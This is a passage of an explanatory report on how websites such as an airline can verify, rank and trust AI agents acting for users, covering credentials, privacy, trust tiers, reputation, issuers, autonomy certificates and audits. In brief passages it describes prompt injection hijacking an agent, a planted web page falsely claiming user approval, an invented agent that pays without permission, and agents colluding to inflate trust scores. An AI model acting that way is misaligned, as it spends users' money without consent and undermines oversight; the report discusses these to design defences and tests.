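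Proof-of-personhood credentials show that the holder is a real and unique person, without giving a name. One issuer, World, scans people's irises with a device called the Orb. Such a credential could stop one person from opening a thousand accounts to hold a thousand seats. But Chan and colleagues point out that it identifies a human, not an AI system. As with a CAPTCHA, the human can also hand the session to an agent afterwards, so the airline would know that a person was behind the request but not whether she was watching what the agent did.

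### Privacy

Much of this evidence has drawbacks for the user. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) reports that identifying agents was a recurring theme at IETF 127, a standards meeting in San Francisco, and asks how it would affect the people the agents act for.

If Northway's label carries the same account reference everywhere, the airline, a pharmacy and a dating site could compare their records and build a profile of the traveller, even though the label doesn't include her name. Chan and colleagues compare this to the way cookies track people across websites. An agent that runs for months would reveal more than one that runs for an hour. The times of its actions or a leak from the deployer's database might be enough to identify its user. A government could also force the deployer to reveal who she is.

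Meunier and Major advise that a signing key should represent a company or a role, never an individual. Northway's customers can follow this advice because they share the company's key, but if a traveller runs her own agent and publishes a key on her own website, every signed request can be traced to her. Meunier and Major accept that their protocol is the wrong choice for an agent meant to stay anonymous.

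Sharing a key also makes it harder to block one user without blocking the others. Biometric Update's *Cloudflare, Tools for Humanity propose identity framework for AI agent access* recounts Cloudflare's example of Ezra, an assistant who runs errands for four clients. If one client uses her to guess passwords at a bank, the bank can only ban Ezra, which also shuts out the other three. *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) describes one remedy, a "Hashed User ID" that lets a website act against a single account behind a shared agent.

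Hashing hides the account name, but a code that stays the same on every website can still be used to track someone. Northway could prevent this by giving the airline and the hotel different codes for the traveller. The two companies would then need Northway's help to share information about an abusive customer, which gives up part of the benefit that Chan and colleagues expected from a shared identifier.

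Selective disclosure lets the agent show only part of a signed label. In one common method, the issuer adds a random number to each entry, hashes each entry separately and signs the list of hashes. The random numbers prevent anyone from guessing the hidden entries from their hashes. The agent then reveals the entries the airline needs, with their random numbers, and the airline hashes them and compares the results with the signed list. For a fare search, the agent could reveal the deployer and the permitted actions but keep the spending limit hidden.

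However, if the agent shows the same signed list at two websites, the websites can recognise the list itself, so Northway would have to issue a new one for each visit. Entries that are harmless separately can also identify someone together. For example, few people fly from Boston to Lisbon on March 4, return on March 11 and need a wheelchair. Selective disclosure also can't stop a website from demanding every entry before it lets the agent in, or from passing on what it has learned.

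Anonymous credentials let a user prove a fact without presenting anything that a website can recognise later. In Cloudflare's *Privacy Pass*, the fact might be that she solved a CAPTCHA, is old enough or has a subscription. Her device gets tokens from an issuer that has checked the fact, and presents them to the websites she visits. According to PC Gamer's *Increasingly the distinction between bots and humans is moot*, the issuer signs the tokens blindly, so it can't connect a token with the person who received it.

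An airline could use such tokens to limit fare holds by issuing ten a month to each customer in good standing and requiring one for every hold. Northway's agent could then hold ten fares for the traveller, and the airline would know only that each request was made for a customer in good standing. Cloudflare wants anonymous credentials for agents because blocking a whole platform after an attack also blocks honest users who, in its example, want to order a pizza.

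Cloudflare is working on a related scheme, PACT, with Chrome, Firefox and Edge. The Next Web's *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Firefox, and Edge* reports that nobody should be able to use PACT's tokens to track people or reconstruct their browsing history. In theory, according to TechSpot (2026), a website would learn that it should welcome a visitor, but not who the visitor was, which other sites they had visited or who had vouched for them.

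The main limit is that anonymity also protects people who misbehave. With simple single-use tokens, the airline can cap the number of holds, but it can't identify the customer who dropped nineteen seats at the deadline or refuse them more tokens. People can also lend or sell tokens. The tokens are less private than they look if few people qualify for one, or if the traveller then logs in or enters her passport number. Cloudflare also concedes that once the system exists, websites may demand proof of more and more facts, such as, in PC Gamer's example, having a Google account.

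Anonymous credentials therefore suit searches and small holds better than they suit the $480 payment, because both sides need a record of the payment in case of a dispute.

### Strength of proof by attribute

These ratings are for an airline that has never dealt with the traveller and has no access to Northway's systems.

| Attribute | Best evidence | What the airline must still trust | Strength |
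|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer | Web Bot Auth signature linked to a known web address | Northway has kept its key secret | Strong |
| Instance | Workload token from the cloud company | The token belongs to this copy only | Moderate |
| Software and tools | Hash signed by the processor | The chip maker, and whoever read the code | Moderate |
| Software and tools, without such a chip | Hash computed by Northway's software | Northway | Weak |
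| Model | Northway's statement | Northway | Weak |
| User | Login confirmed by an identity provider | The user hasn't shared her login | Strong |
| Authority to act for a company | Official register or signed grant | The company's records are up to date | Weak to moderate |
| Limits of delegation | Signed record of what the user accepted | The rule matches the words she saw | Moderate |
| The $200 rule | Processor-signed hash of code that an expert has read | Northway counts all of the spending | Moderate |
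| Approval of one payment | Exact terms signed on the user's own device | The agent doesn't control the device | Strong |
| Purpose | User's statement, compared with the agent's behaviour | The user is honest | Weak |
| User's attention | Time on screen and tests with planted errors | She read this request | Weak |
| No human took part | Northway's log | The log covers every way to instruct the agent | Very weak |

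## How do labels become trust tiers and access rules?

Once the airline knows which entries to believe, it must still decide what an agent may do. No employee can weigh fifteen entries before every fare search, so the airline needs rules that software can apply automatically. One approach is to sort agents into trust tiers, each with its own access rights. *Agent Identity Framework* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a very simple rule of this kind, in which the airline sets a minimum level and its software refuses any agent below it.

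Whether such a rule works depends on what the levels measure. Four systems published in 2026 each measure something different, and a fully autonomous agent can reach the top level in all of them.

### Levels of assurance about identity

Sharif's Internet-Draft from August 2026 defines five levels, each of which adds requirements to those of the level below. An agent carries a "passport", a signed file that gives its public key, its user, the issuer and an expiry date.

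| Level | What it adds | Typical use, according to Sharif |
|---|---|---|
| L0, unsigned | Nothing | Testing and isolated systems |
| L1, identified | An issuer has signed the passport | Low-stakes dealings |
| L2, verified | The service has chosen to accept that issuer | Ordinary business use |
| L3, scanned | The issuer has verified where the code came from, and the agent has passed an automated security scan | Consumer services |
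| L4, audited | A qualified person has audited the agent's security, and services must check for cancelled passports | Regulated finance, health care and government |

The levels don't depend on whether a person approves the agent's actions. An L4 agent could buy tickets without its user approving any of the purchases. If a traveller runs her own agent and signs its passport herself, the agent stays at L0 even if she approves every click, unless the airline makes an exception.

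An agent's level can vary between services because L2 requires the service to recognise the agent's issuer. Northway's agent might be L2 at one airline and L1 at another. The levels are cumulative, so even an agent with an excellent audit drops to L1 if the airline doesn't recognise its issuer. The sample passport in the draft gives the agent's level as L2, and the issuer signs that statement, but an issuer can't know which services recognise it. The airline should therefore work out the level from the evidence and ignore the one in the passport.

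Sharif places the check in a "Trust Gate", software that handles each request before it reaches the service's own systems. The gate checks the passport, the level, the service's policy, the context (such as a spending limit) and whether the issuer has cancelled the passport. It can turn away an agent that has permission to pay if the agent has been behaving oddly. The gate returns either "allow" or "deny" with a reason, and a denial also includes whether the agent can appeal. It has no option to ask the user first, which is often what an airline would want.

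The draft's threat model also leaves out prompt injection. If a web page hijacks an L4 agent, the agent remains L4 until someone notices.

### Tiers based on hardware

The draft *Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026) ranks agents by what protects their cryptographic keys. An agent can enrol with a security chip in its computer (the "sovereign" tier), a smart card ("portable"), a secure enclave ("enclave") or software alone ("declared"). Agents with hardware protection start at a higher tier, while software-only agents have to build a reputation from a baseline. This version expired on November 24, 2026.

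The main purpose of requiring a hardware key for each identity is to prevent Sybil attacks, in which one person creates many identities. Nobody can copy the key out of the hardware, so 500 identities require 500 devices. If a smart card costs $40, someone who wants 500 identities to tie up an airline's seats would have to spend $20,000, which is probably more than the prank is worth. But a thief who uses each identity once, to buy a ticket with a stolen payment card and resell it for $300, would still make $260 per identity. The hardware requirement therefore works better against large numbers of low-value abuses than against a few lucrative ones.

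These tiers are even further from measuring oversight than Sharif's levels are. Drake designed the registry for autonomous agents and robots and states that it accommodates human operators but doesn't require them. An agent in the highest tier may therefore have no person responsible for it.

### Recognising the user

Cloudflare's *Agents aren't humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) starts from the problem that when millions of people use a website through agents, the website's operator sees only the intermediaries. In the post, Cloudflare launched Trusted Agent Delegation (TAD), a project with Tools for Humanity, which offers the World ID credential. According to Rijo, its guiding principle is that an intermediary should change neither the business relationship between a user and a website nor either side's security responsibilities.

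TAD has four levels of user identification, and Biometric Update reports that a website could require a higher one for riskier actions.

| Level | What the website can recognise | What an airline could do about abuse |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Only the agent | Restrict Northway's agent for every customer |
| Session | One agent instance during one session | End the session that is holding twenty seats |
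| Account | The same user in later sessions | Refuse that customer's holds tomorrow as well |
| Unique | The same person everywhere | Refuse them even if they switch to another company's agent |

The account-level identifier can come from the deployer or a third party, but the unique-level identifier must come from a third party, as with a government ID or World ID. Tools for Humanity, which develops World ID, would benefit if websites required the unique level. An identifier that works everywhere also lets websites track people, as would reusing the same account reference.

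These levels show whether the airline can act against one bad customer without shutting out the rest, which Sharif's and Drake's levels mostly don't. They don't show how closely that customer supervises her agent, since she can scan her iris on Monday and leave the agent to spend money until Friday.

TAD expects websites to judge more than the user. According to Rijo, Cloudflare wants the agent and its deployer to be recognisable and accountable too, because an agent can run around the clock, do many things at once and keep going through friction that would make a person give up. This argument covers agents that run on a company's servers, and Cloudflare treats agents on the user's own device separately.

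### What the agent may do

In October 2026, Meta and Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, announced the Personal Agent Protocol, nicknamed Poppy, which gives agents different levels of access. An agent can begin as a guest, which may be enough to check whether a product is in stock. The Paypers' *Meta and Sierra develop AI agent protocol* describes how the customer can then sign in and choose read-only or write access. The agent gets only the access that both the customer and the business allow.

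The Personal Agent Protocol site uses a hotel to illustrate levels of access between blocking agents and giving them full access. Any agent may search for rooms, an agent whose user has signed in may see that user's reservations, and an agent needs the user's approval to book a room.

Version 1.0 followed on November 13. Park (2026), in *Personal Agent Protocol 1.0 공개*, reproduces a sample file that a company would publish on its website. The file names each permission, explains it in plain words, and states whether it involves personal data and what kind of change it allows. Seeing orders changes nothing, but permission to exchange items or alter bookings is marked "irreversible".

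These hints are useful because they describe the harm an action could do, which the other systems leave out. They are also coarse, since one permission covers both exchanging a jacket and changing a booking, and both get the same warning. The Paypers lists limits on specific actions as one possible later addition.

Poppy appears to be widely adopted. Park reports that every Shopify store publishes a Poppy file automatically and that Muse, Meta's personal agent, looks for one on every site it visits. But when Park checked three Shopify stores and the banking company Mercury on November 17, their files still followed version 0.4, so an agent that supports only version 1.0 can't use them.

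### Whether any service uses oversight

| System | What rises with the level | How a fully autonomous agent can reach the top |
|---|---|---|
| Sharif | Checks on the issuer, code and security | It passes an audit |
| Drake | Protection of the agent's key | It runs on a machine with a security chip |
| TAD | How reliably the website recognises the user | Its user supplies a unique ID |
| Poppy | What the agent may do | Its user grants write access |

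A service that uses one of these rankings to measure supervision will admit well-identified agents that nobody watches and turn away closely watched agents that lack the right documentation.

Some companies do make access depend on oversight, but they do it one action at a time. The clearest case is Agent Profiles, which Walmart has started to introduce, according to Digiday's *Walmart is letting Meta’s Muse shop its shelves*. Each agent gets its own profile in the customer's account, so she can tell its purchases from hers. She can require approval for every purchase or set a limit, such as $50, $100 or $200, within which the agent can buy without approval. She can also switch off the agent's access at any time.

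This is nearly the same as Northway's $200 rule, except that Walmart, not the deployer, controls the setting, so Walmart doesn't have to rely on a label as evidence that the agent asks first. But the setting covers only one store, so limits at several stores add up and no store can see the total.

Two companies that use Poppy have similar rules. Park reports that Turkish Airlines lets agents look up fares, flight status and bookings, and search for business-class upgrades for loyalty programme members, but the user must approve before any payment. Buying tickets within the chat is still in development. Mercury lets agents request transfers but sends the money only after the request goes through the account's own approval policy.

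Walmart's customers choose the access rule, while Turkish Airlines and Mercury apply their rules to the payment itself. None of the three bases access on an overall oversight level in the agent's label. This fits the evidence on human review, which showed that "supervised" is a poor guide to how safe an agent is.

### A policy for the airline

The airline's policy can combine how strongly the agent's identity is verified, how much oversight the requested action has and how much harm the action could do. Instead of allowing or refusing a request outright, the airline can use step-up approval, pausing the request and asking the customer to confirm it.

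The rules in the table below are invented. A known deployer is one whose signature the airline can check and whose past bookings it has on record. An agent from any other deployer is an unknown agent. The airline can verify the approvals, for example by checking a signature made on the traveller's phone.

| Action | Harm it could do | Unknown agent | Known deployer, no approval | Known deployer, within limits the user approved | Known deployer, user approved this action |
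|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search fares | Slows the website | Allow, 20 an hour | Allow, 100 an hour | Allow, 100 an hour | Allow, 100 an hour |
| Hold a fare | Takes a seat off sale for a few hours | Step-up | Allow, two at a time | Allow, two at a time | Allow, two at a time |
| Buy a refundable ticket | Small loss, mostly reversible | Step-up | Step-up | Allow | Allow |
| Buy a non-refundable ticket | Loses the price of the ticket | Step-up | Step-up | Allow up to $200, otherwise step-up | Allow |
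| Transfer air miles to a stranger | Empties the account for good | Refuse | Refuse | Step-up | Allow |

Oversight makes no difference to searches, because there is almost nothing for a person to prevent. It matters most for the non-refundable ticket and the air miles. If the airline can confirm the traveller's approval at 2:32 p.m., Northway's request to pay $480 falls in the last column and the sale goes through. If the approval is missing or doesn't match the fare, the airline asks her instead of losing the sale.

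A single number can't capture the whole policy. An unknown agent may search but not transfer miles, and a known one may hold a seat but not spend freely, so "level 3" would need a different meaning in each row.

Step-up approval can wait until the traveller is available. Help Net Security describes how an agent using Descope's Envoy could find a flight overnight, hold the fare and send a request showing the airline, times and total price, which the traveller approves from her phone the next morning. Her approval should cover one exact offer. *Personal Agent Protocol 0.11* (Charles, 2026) describes an extension to an early draft of Poppy in which the company proposes an action and numbers each revision, and the person approves one revision. If the fare rises from $480 to $520, that is a new revision and the traveller has to approve again. According to Park, signed approvals and payments tied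 to an approval are still on Poppy's roadmap.

When an unknown agent tries to make a purchase, the airline should ask the customer to approve it through a phone number or app already linked to her account. If the airline used contact details supplied by the agent, a thief could approve his own purchase. A customer without an account would have to finish the purchase herself.

Step-up approval also requires attention, and people who see many requests stop reading them. Biometric Update reports that in a survey of 2,026 US adults by the fraud-prevention company SEON, 43 percent doubted they could tell whether an agent's request was legitimate. The airline should therefore save approval requests for the lower rows of the table.

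### The arithmetic of admission

How sure does the airline have to be before it sells a ticket to an agent without asking anyone? All the figures here are invented. Suppose a good sale earns the airline $20, and a bad one costs it $600 because of fraud, a hijacked agent or a mistake that leads to a refund. If *p* is the chance that a sale is bad, the airline gains on average when

(1 − *p*) × $20 > *p* × $600

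which means that *p* must be below 20/620, or 3.2 percent. One bad sale wipes out the profit from thirty good ones.

Now suppose 5 percent of the agents that want to buy are bad, so out of 1,000 agents, 950 are good and 50 are bad. If the airline can't tell good agents from bad ones, it should refuse them all. But suppose 90 percent of the good agents carry a certain label and only 30 percent of the bad ones do.

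| Group | Good agents | Bad agents | Share that is bad | Result if the airline sells to them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 950 | 50 | 5.0% | Loses $11,000 |
| Agents with the label | 855 | 15 | 1.7% | Gains $8,100 |
| Agents without it | 95 | 35 | 26.9% | Loses $19,100 |
| Agents with the label, if every bad agent copies it | 855 | 50 | 5.5% | Loses $12,900 |

The airline should sell to the labelled agents, even though 15 of them are bad. An imperfect label is still useful if it is rare enough among bad agents.

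If all 50 bad agents copy the label, the labelled group has a slightly higher share of bad agents than the whole population, because 95 good agents don't have the label. The break-even point comes when 57 percent of the bad agents carry it. The percentage may start well below that and rise towards it, because the access that comes with the label gives bad agents a reason to get it.

The result also depends on the share of all agents that are bad. If that share rises from 5 to 10 percent and nothing else changes, 3.6 percent of the labelled agents are bad, and the airline should no longer sell to them automatically. An airline that sets its rules when fraud is low may have to change them when fraud rises.

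The same calculation explains why the policy is looser in the upper rows. The highest acceptable chance of harm is the gain divided by the gain plus the loss. If a hold is worth $1 to the airline and a bad hold costs $9, the limit is 10 percent, so only labelled agents pass. If a search is worth 2 cents and an abusive one costs 1 cent, the limit is 67 percent, so the airline can serve all agents.

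Step-up approval can save some of the unlabelled sales, but it leaves little room for error. Suppose 76 of the 95 good customers respond to the request. The airline gains $320 if 2 of the 35 bad agents get past the check, but loses $280 if 3 do. Approval by the account holder can stop a hijacked agent or someone using a stolen password, but not a dishonest account holder, who can approve the fraudulent purchase herself.

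### Limiting the action instead

Perhaps the airline should ignore what the agent is and set strict limits on every action that apply to every visitor, whether a person, a supervised agent or an autonomous one. An article in Biometric Update about an office assistant takes this approach, basing permissions on the actions the agent should be allowed to take rather than on what kind of agent it is.

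In the article's example, an employee called Emily wants to view a dashboard. The system records the agent, her account, the dashboard and the one permitted action, submitting a single request for viewing access. If the agent asks for a different dashboard or more access, Emily has to confirm again. Her approval never becomes a general role that the agent can use for other purposes. Because the permission is so narrow, it hardly matters whether the agent is L1 or L4.

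Two of this approach's advantages are that the airline needs fewer statements it can't verify, and that it treats people and agents alike.

The airline can also sell profitably to unlabelled agents, without anyone having to prove anything, if it reduces its loss from each bad sale. Suppose it waits a day before issuing their tickets, so that it can cancel most of the bad sales, and a bad sale costs it only $50. The acceptable chance of harm then rises from 3.2 to 28.6 percent. Only 26.9 percent of the unlabelled agents are bad, so the airline can sell to all of them and make a small profit.

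According to Biometric Update, Cloudflare and Tools for Humanity argue that agents usually ask for broad permissions and get them, and that consumers may prefer an agent with no limits to a restrictive one. This is a good argument against relying on agents to ask for less, but a weaker one against limits that the airline enforces itself, because those apply equally to every agent that identifies itself. An unrestricted agent could still get around them by logging in with the traveller's password and posing as her.

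A better reason to keep some identity is that many limits require counting actions per customer. An agent could evade a limit of two holds at a time by opening ten sessions and holding two seats in each, unless the airline recognises the same customer across sessions, as at TAD's account level. Similarly, each of 3,000 fare searches may be harmless by itself, and the airline notices the problem only if it knows that they come from the same source.

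Limits also can't make every mistake minor. The traveller may need a flight that leaves in three hours and be unable to wait a day. After something goes wrong, the airline also needs to know whom to contact to keep it from happening again.

So the objection holds for a general oversight level, but not for the whole label. The airline should first set limits on the action. To apply them, it needs to know who the deployer is and have some stable reference to the customer. It also needs the user's approval for actions it can't make easy to undo. Once it has these, knowing whether the agent is "supervised" in general adds little.

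### Building and losing a reputation

Labels describe an agent before the airline has dealt with it, but over time the airline gathers its own evidence. Sharif suggests considering how long the service has known the agent, how it has behaved, what other services report about it, whether anyone has verified its code, and how reliable its issuer is. Repeated good behaviour should raise trust by less each time, and one serious violation should lower trust by more than one good action can raise it.

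The airline has to decide whose record to keep. An instance has almost no history, and a customer's record builds up slowly. To be 95 percent confident that fewer than 3.2 percent of the bookings made by a customer's agent go wrong, the airline would have to see 92 in a row without a problem. A customer who flies four times a year would take 23 years to reach that number.

Northway as a whole could reach 92 bookings in a morning, so its record is much better evidence about the product than a single customer's record, although it doesn't show differences between customers. The airline can use the product's record to set general rules and the customer's record to catch repeated abuse.

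A patient fraudster can also build a clean record, for example by making twenty honest purchases of $50 before a dishonest one of $5,000. The airline can discourage this by raising an account's limit slowly, so that one fraud never brings in much more than the record cost to build. Sharif also warns that agents may collude by praising one another to raise their scores. Reports from services that have lost or earned real money from an agent should count for more than praise from other agents.

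When an agent misbehaves, the airline can demote it without banning it. If version 4.2 of Northway's agent starts buying tickets for the wrong dates, the airline could require step-up approval for all of that version's payments without restricting its searches. If one customer is causing the problem, the airline should demote that customer's account instead. In TAD, websites would report abusive users to the deployer, which would have to act against them, much as email companies act on reports of spam. If a deployer ignored the reports, websites might block its agent for everybody.

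Cloudflare already removes verified status from bots in its directory that abuse trust on its network, according to its *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet*. Cloudflare advises most websites to allow verified bots, so losing this status could affect an agent on many sites. Biometric Update reports that the company will soon also require deployers to show how they hold their users accountable.

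A false complaint, or one from a competitor, could therefore cut off thousands of honest customers. Sharif compares a trust score to a credit score and argues that the deployer should be able to learn why a service refused its agent, challenge false reports and earn back trust. Sharif writes, "A trust system without recourse is a blacklist." Requiring services to give reasons also makes it harder for an airline to demote agents that compare its fares with a rival's and then claim it did so for security.

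Drake proposes a stricter rule for past behavior. Each identity in its registry is permanent and keeps its reputation forever, even though the owner can disable a lost or stolen device. This prevents an agent from escaping a bad record by registering again on the same hardware. But an agent that bought the wrong tickets because of a bug would still have that on its record years after its deployer fixed the bug. Services would have to decide for themselves how quickly to discount old incidents.

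### Agents with no history

A new agent has no record, and neither does a bad agent that has just changed its name. If the airline is generous to newcomers, any agent can escape a poor reputation by starting again, but if it is harsh, honest newcomers never get the chance to build a record.

To join Cloudflare's programme, for example, deployers must apply, meet the company's policy and send enough traffic, according to Agent Community's critical account, *Web Bot Auth, not for agents*. Cloudflare removes agents that stop sending traffic and lists them again when they resume. Large deployers can easily meet the traffic threshold, but an agent that a traveller built for four trips a year never will, however well it behaves.

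New agents need ways to get access without a track record. They could start with actions that can do the airline little harm, such as searches and refundable tickets. An established deployer could also vouch for an agent and accept some of the losses if it misbehaves. Tying identities to hardware can help too, since a new name then requires a new device, but it would exclude people whose computers have no suitable chip.

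The most useful option for the $480 flight is to have the traveller approve that one purchase. Suppose Northway opened yesterday and the airline has never heard of it. The traveller has had an account with the airline for six years, and the airline can send the exact fare to her phone. If she approves it, the airline can sell to a customer it already knows, and Northway gets the first entry in its record.

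## Who issues and audits the labels?

The airline can tell from a signature who signed a label, but it must still decide whether to trust the signer, as Chan and colleagues point out. Northway's label could come from Northway itself, a network company that handles its traffic or payments, an independent certifier or a public registry.

### Four kinds of issuer

| Issuer | What it can observe | What it can't observe | What it gains by being lenient |
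|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer | Code, instructions, tools, actions and approval requests | Whether the user reads the requests | Better access for its own agent |
| Network company | Traffic or payments at many services | The agent's instructions, and usually the user's approval | More traffic or payments to handle |
| Independent certifier | Whatever the developer hands over, and the results of its own tests | The agent's behaviour after the tests | Repeat business from developers |
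| Public registry | Who controls a web domain, and which versions they declare | What the software does | More registrations |

The deployer knows the most about an agent but also has the clearest conflict of interest. Browserbase, which supplies web browsing to AI applications, announced that Web Bot Auth would let it "assert the good intentions" of its customers' agents in a cryptographically secure way, but it would be vouching for its own customers. Deployers do have a reputation to lose. In the SEON survey, 65 percent of US adults said they would hold the company behind an agent responsible for fraud, according to Biometric Update.

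A network company sees less of each agent but can compare many of them. In one 24-hour period, Cloudflare recorded 206 million checks by Precursor, software that looks for signs of automation, such as cursor movements, throughout a visit. Cloudflare found that visits often pass from a person to an agent and back. These checks provide some evidence of whether a person takes part, but not of what that person approved.

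Payment companies can see purchases at several merchants. Mastercard is testing a score in the US that estimates how likely it is that an AI agent started a transaction, according to The Paypers' *Mastercard adds AI agent trust services to Agent Pay*. In its example, an assistant books flights, a hotel and transport after one approval. If the traveller used one card for everything, Mastercard could add up the payments and check Northway's $200 rule, which the airline can't do alone.

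Network companies have incentives to be both strict and lenient with agents. Cloudflare sells protection to websites, which would have little use for a list full of abusive agents. But Bryan Becker, a product director there, argues that agents need more access, because otherwise people will switch to agents that ignore the rules. Mastercard earns money when payments go through, but it also needs banks to trust its signals.

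A certifier can read code that Northway would never publish. But if Northway pays for the review and can switch certifiers, a strict certifier may lose customers to a lax one. A public registry can treat every applicant alike, but only by checking very little.

The airline could rely on a different issuer for each part of the label: a registry for the deployer's domain, a certifier for the $200 rule, and the traveller's wallet for her approval.

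### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body certify the highest level at which an agent may operate, on their scale from 1, where the user does most of the work, to 5, where she can only watch or shut the agent down. The certifier could be a government agency such as the UK AI Security Institute, a nonprofit such as METR, which evaluates AI models, or a company. Certification would work as follows:

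1. The developer gives the certifier a working agent, deployed privately for testing, and a document called an autonomy case.
2. The certifier runs private tests to see whether the agent behaves as the case claims.
3. If it does, the certifier issues a certificate for that level. If it doesn't, the developer can submit a revised agent, a revised case or both.
4. The developer stores the certificate with the agent's other data, where services and other agents can read it.

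An autonomy case is an argument that an agent will operate at a given level of autonomy and no higher. It is modeled on the safety case, which is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. The autonomy case lists the objectives the agent must meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments and the conditions under which they hold.

In a level 4 case for Northway, one objective might be that the agent never spends more than $200 in total without the traveller's approval. The argument might be that the payment tool won't work without a signature from her wallet, and the evidence might be 5,000 simulated bookings. The case would hold for Gemini 4 Neon with a browser, an email account and a payment card, on travel websites.

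The certificate covers only that combination of model, instructions, tools and setting, and a change to any of them can invalidate it. In one of Feng and colleagues' examples, an agent gains a tool for changing a database and may need approval in more situations. In another, an agent moves from a document editor to a shared whiteboard and can divide new kinds of work with its user. The developer would then have to repeat the procedure to renew the certificate, though the certifier could review minor changes faster.

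Renewing the certificate would be awkward for a consumer product. A traveller who connects her calendar has added a tool, so her copy of the agent no longer matches the one the certifier tested. Northway could submit the agent with every tool it supports and block the rest. But if Northway releases a new version every two weeks and each review takes four weeks, the certificate will never match the latest version.

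Feng and colleagues judge that a level 4 agent that can earn money after one simple approval poses similar risks to a level 5 agent that can earn it alone, so they don't treat a lower level as proof of lower risk. They would use the certificate partly to decide what to test. An agent at level 4 or 5 might be tested on its long-term planning, and one at level 2 or 3 on how it decides when to consult its user.

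### What assisted evaluation measures

A certifier can begin by reading the agent's code, which takes few resources but doesn't show how the agent and its user interact. Feng and colleagues therefore outline an "assisted evaluation", in which the agent works through a set of tasks with a user available to help. The user can be a person or another AI, and records all the help the agent gets.

1. The tester sets a pass mark, such as completing 90 percent of the tasks correctly.
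2. The agent tries the tasks with no help. If it reaches the pass mark on all the main tasks, it is at level 5.
3. If it falls short, it tries again with a user who gives the kind of help expected at level 4, such as approving or rejecting an action.
4. If it still falls short, the user adds the help expected at level 3, and so on down the scale until the agent passes.
5. The tester uses the record of the successful round to assign a level.

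An agent at level 1 would need five rounds. To save money, the tester can start at the level the agent seems to be on, then offer less help if it passes and more if it fails.

This procedure finds the least help an agent needs to succeed, but the airline wants to know what the agent will do without permission. In the invented results below, two agents each make 100 bookings above $200, and the pass mark is 90.

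| Agent | Correct with no user | Correct with a user who approves or rejects | Level | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 97 | 4 | It waits |
| B | 82 | 96 | 4 | It pays anyway |

Both agents are rated level 4, although B will spend the traveller's money without her permission and made 18 wrong bookings when working alone. If the pass mark were 80, B would move to level 5 without any change in its behaviour. A clumsy agent can therefore look better supervised than a skilled one, because its mistakes lower its level.

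The opposite error is also possible. An agent might consult its user about every choice but carry on by itself if she doesn't reply, and get 95 bookings right that way. It would be at level 5 even if, in practice, its users answer every question. Level 5 is a reasonable upper limit for this agent but a poor description of how it normally runs.

Although Feng and colleagues separate autonomy from capability, the result of this test depends heavily on capability. The test would be useful to a developer deciding how much human help to build in. For a certificate, the tester should instead use the private tests to try to make the agent exceed its autonomy level. The tester could refuse approval, not answer, or plant a web page claiming that the traveller has already agreed, and then count the payments that go through. Agent A would pass the test in which nobody answers, and agent B would fail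 it every time. The certificate would still not show whether users read what they approve.

### Cloudflare's verified agents

Cloudflare runs the most developed programme of this kind, though it certifies conduct on the web, not autonomy. According to Cloudflare's *Verified bots* (2026), an agent must identify itself honestly, through a Web Bot Auth signature, a published list of IP addresses or a similar method. It must also behave acceptably, which includes obeying robots.txt, making requests at a reasonable rate and not attacking websites or getting around their owners' wishes.

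Laxman's *BotBase for Operators* explains that applicants to Cloudflare's bot directory declare what their bot does, how it uses the content it reads and who runs it. Cloudflare's staff used to review every application by hand, but the number of new bots submitted each year has grown about sevenfold since 2023. Software now checks whether the bot is already listed, whether its user-agent string is distinctive and whether its method of identification works. Staff review the doubtful cases, and rejected applicants are told why and can reapply. Biometric Update reports that the directory has more than 800 entries and receives about 50 applications a week.

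These automatic checks verify identity. Cloudflare has to judge conduct mainly from traffic, and it can remove a bot whose traffic doesn't match its stated purpose or whose deployer hasn't fixed its security flaws. It could notice from traffic that a supposed booking agent was copying every fare on a site, but not that the agent had skipped an approval.

Since July 2026, Cloudflare has also marked each entry as "direct" if only the deployer can send requests, or "intermediary" if many users can. Northway's agent would be an intermediary. Cloudflare is experimenting with passing on information about the users of such agents.

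Cloudflare plans to make deployers show how they hold their users accountable, but has given no date. The requirement's value will depend on what evidence Cloudflare accepts. A written policy would be easy to produce, so Cloudflare would learn more by requiring Northway to report how many complaints it received, how many accounts it restricted and how long that took. Cloudflare could test the answers by opening a Northway account, misusing it and reporting it.

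### The Agent Name Service

A public registry can cover far more agents because it requires less information about each one. In November 2026 the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, launched the Agent Name Service (ANS) as one of its projects, with support from eleven organisations. ANS ties each version of an agent to a web domain with a name such as "ans://v1.4.2.travel.example.com", an example from It's FOSS's *Agent Name Service is Now Part of The Linux Foundation*.

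Courtney, Narajala and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)*, describe the registration process in an Internet-Draft from April:

1. Northway submits its domain, the agent's version number, at least one address for reaching the agent and a request for an identity certificate.
2. The registrar's software checks that Northway controls the domain, for example by having it publish a particular code there.
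3. The registrar obtains an identity certificate for that version and, if Northway needs one, an ordinary web certificate for the domain.
4. The registrar adds the registration to a public log.
5. Northway publishes records in the domain name system, the internet's address book, that point to the log entry.

A service that deals with the agent can check its web certificate ("Bronze"), compare the certificate with a record in the domain name system ("Silver") and look up the log entry as well ("Gold"). These names describe only how thoroughly the service has checked. A fraudster who registers his own domain properly can pass all three checks.

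Every change to the agent's software needs a new version number and registration. Courtney and colleagues want this rule to prevent a supplier from passing an audit and then quietly changing its model. The log can show which version Northway declared and when, so an auditor could tie a report to that version. But if Northway changes the model without registering the change, the registrar cannot detect this directly.

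The April draft of ANS leaves an agent's governance and behaviour to other assessors and lists proof of the running software as future work. When the Linux Foundation (2026) announced its plans for ANS in June, it said users could verify an agent's permissions and whether its code had changed, which is more than the draft supports. A deployer can publish links to outside audits next to its registration, which would be a natural place for an autonomy certificate.

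### Audits after issue

A label can become false the day after the issuer signs it. Auditors can keep checking it by reading logs, comparing approvals with payments, making test purchases and following up complaints.

A tamper-evident log prevents anyone from changing past entries unnoticed. The software behind the ANS log hashes each entry, then hashes the results together until a single code, the root, remains. Altering an old entry changes the root, so anyone who saved the earlier root can detect the change. Proving that a log of a billion entries contains a particular entry takes about 30 hashes, or less than a kilobyte of data.

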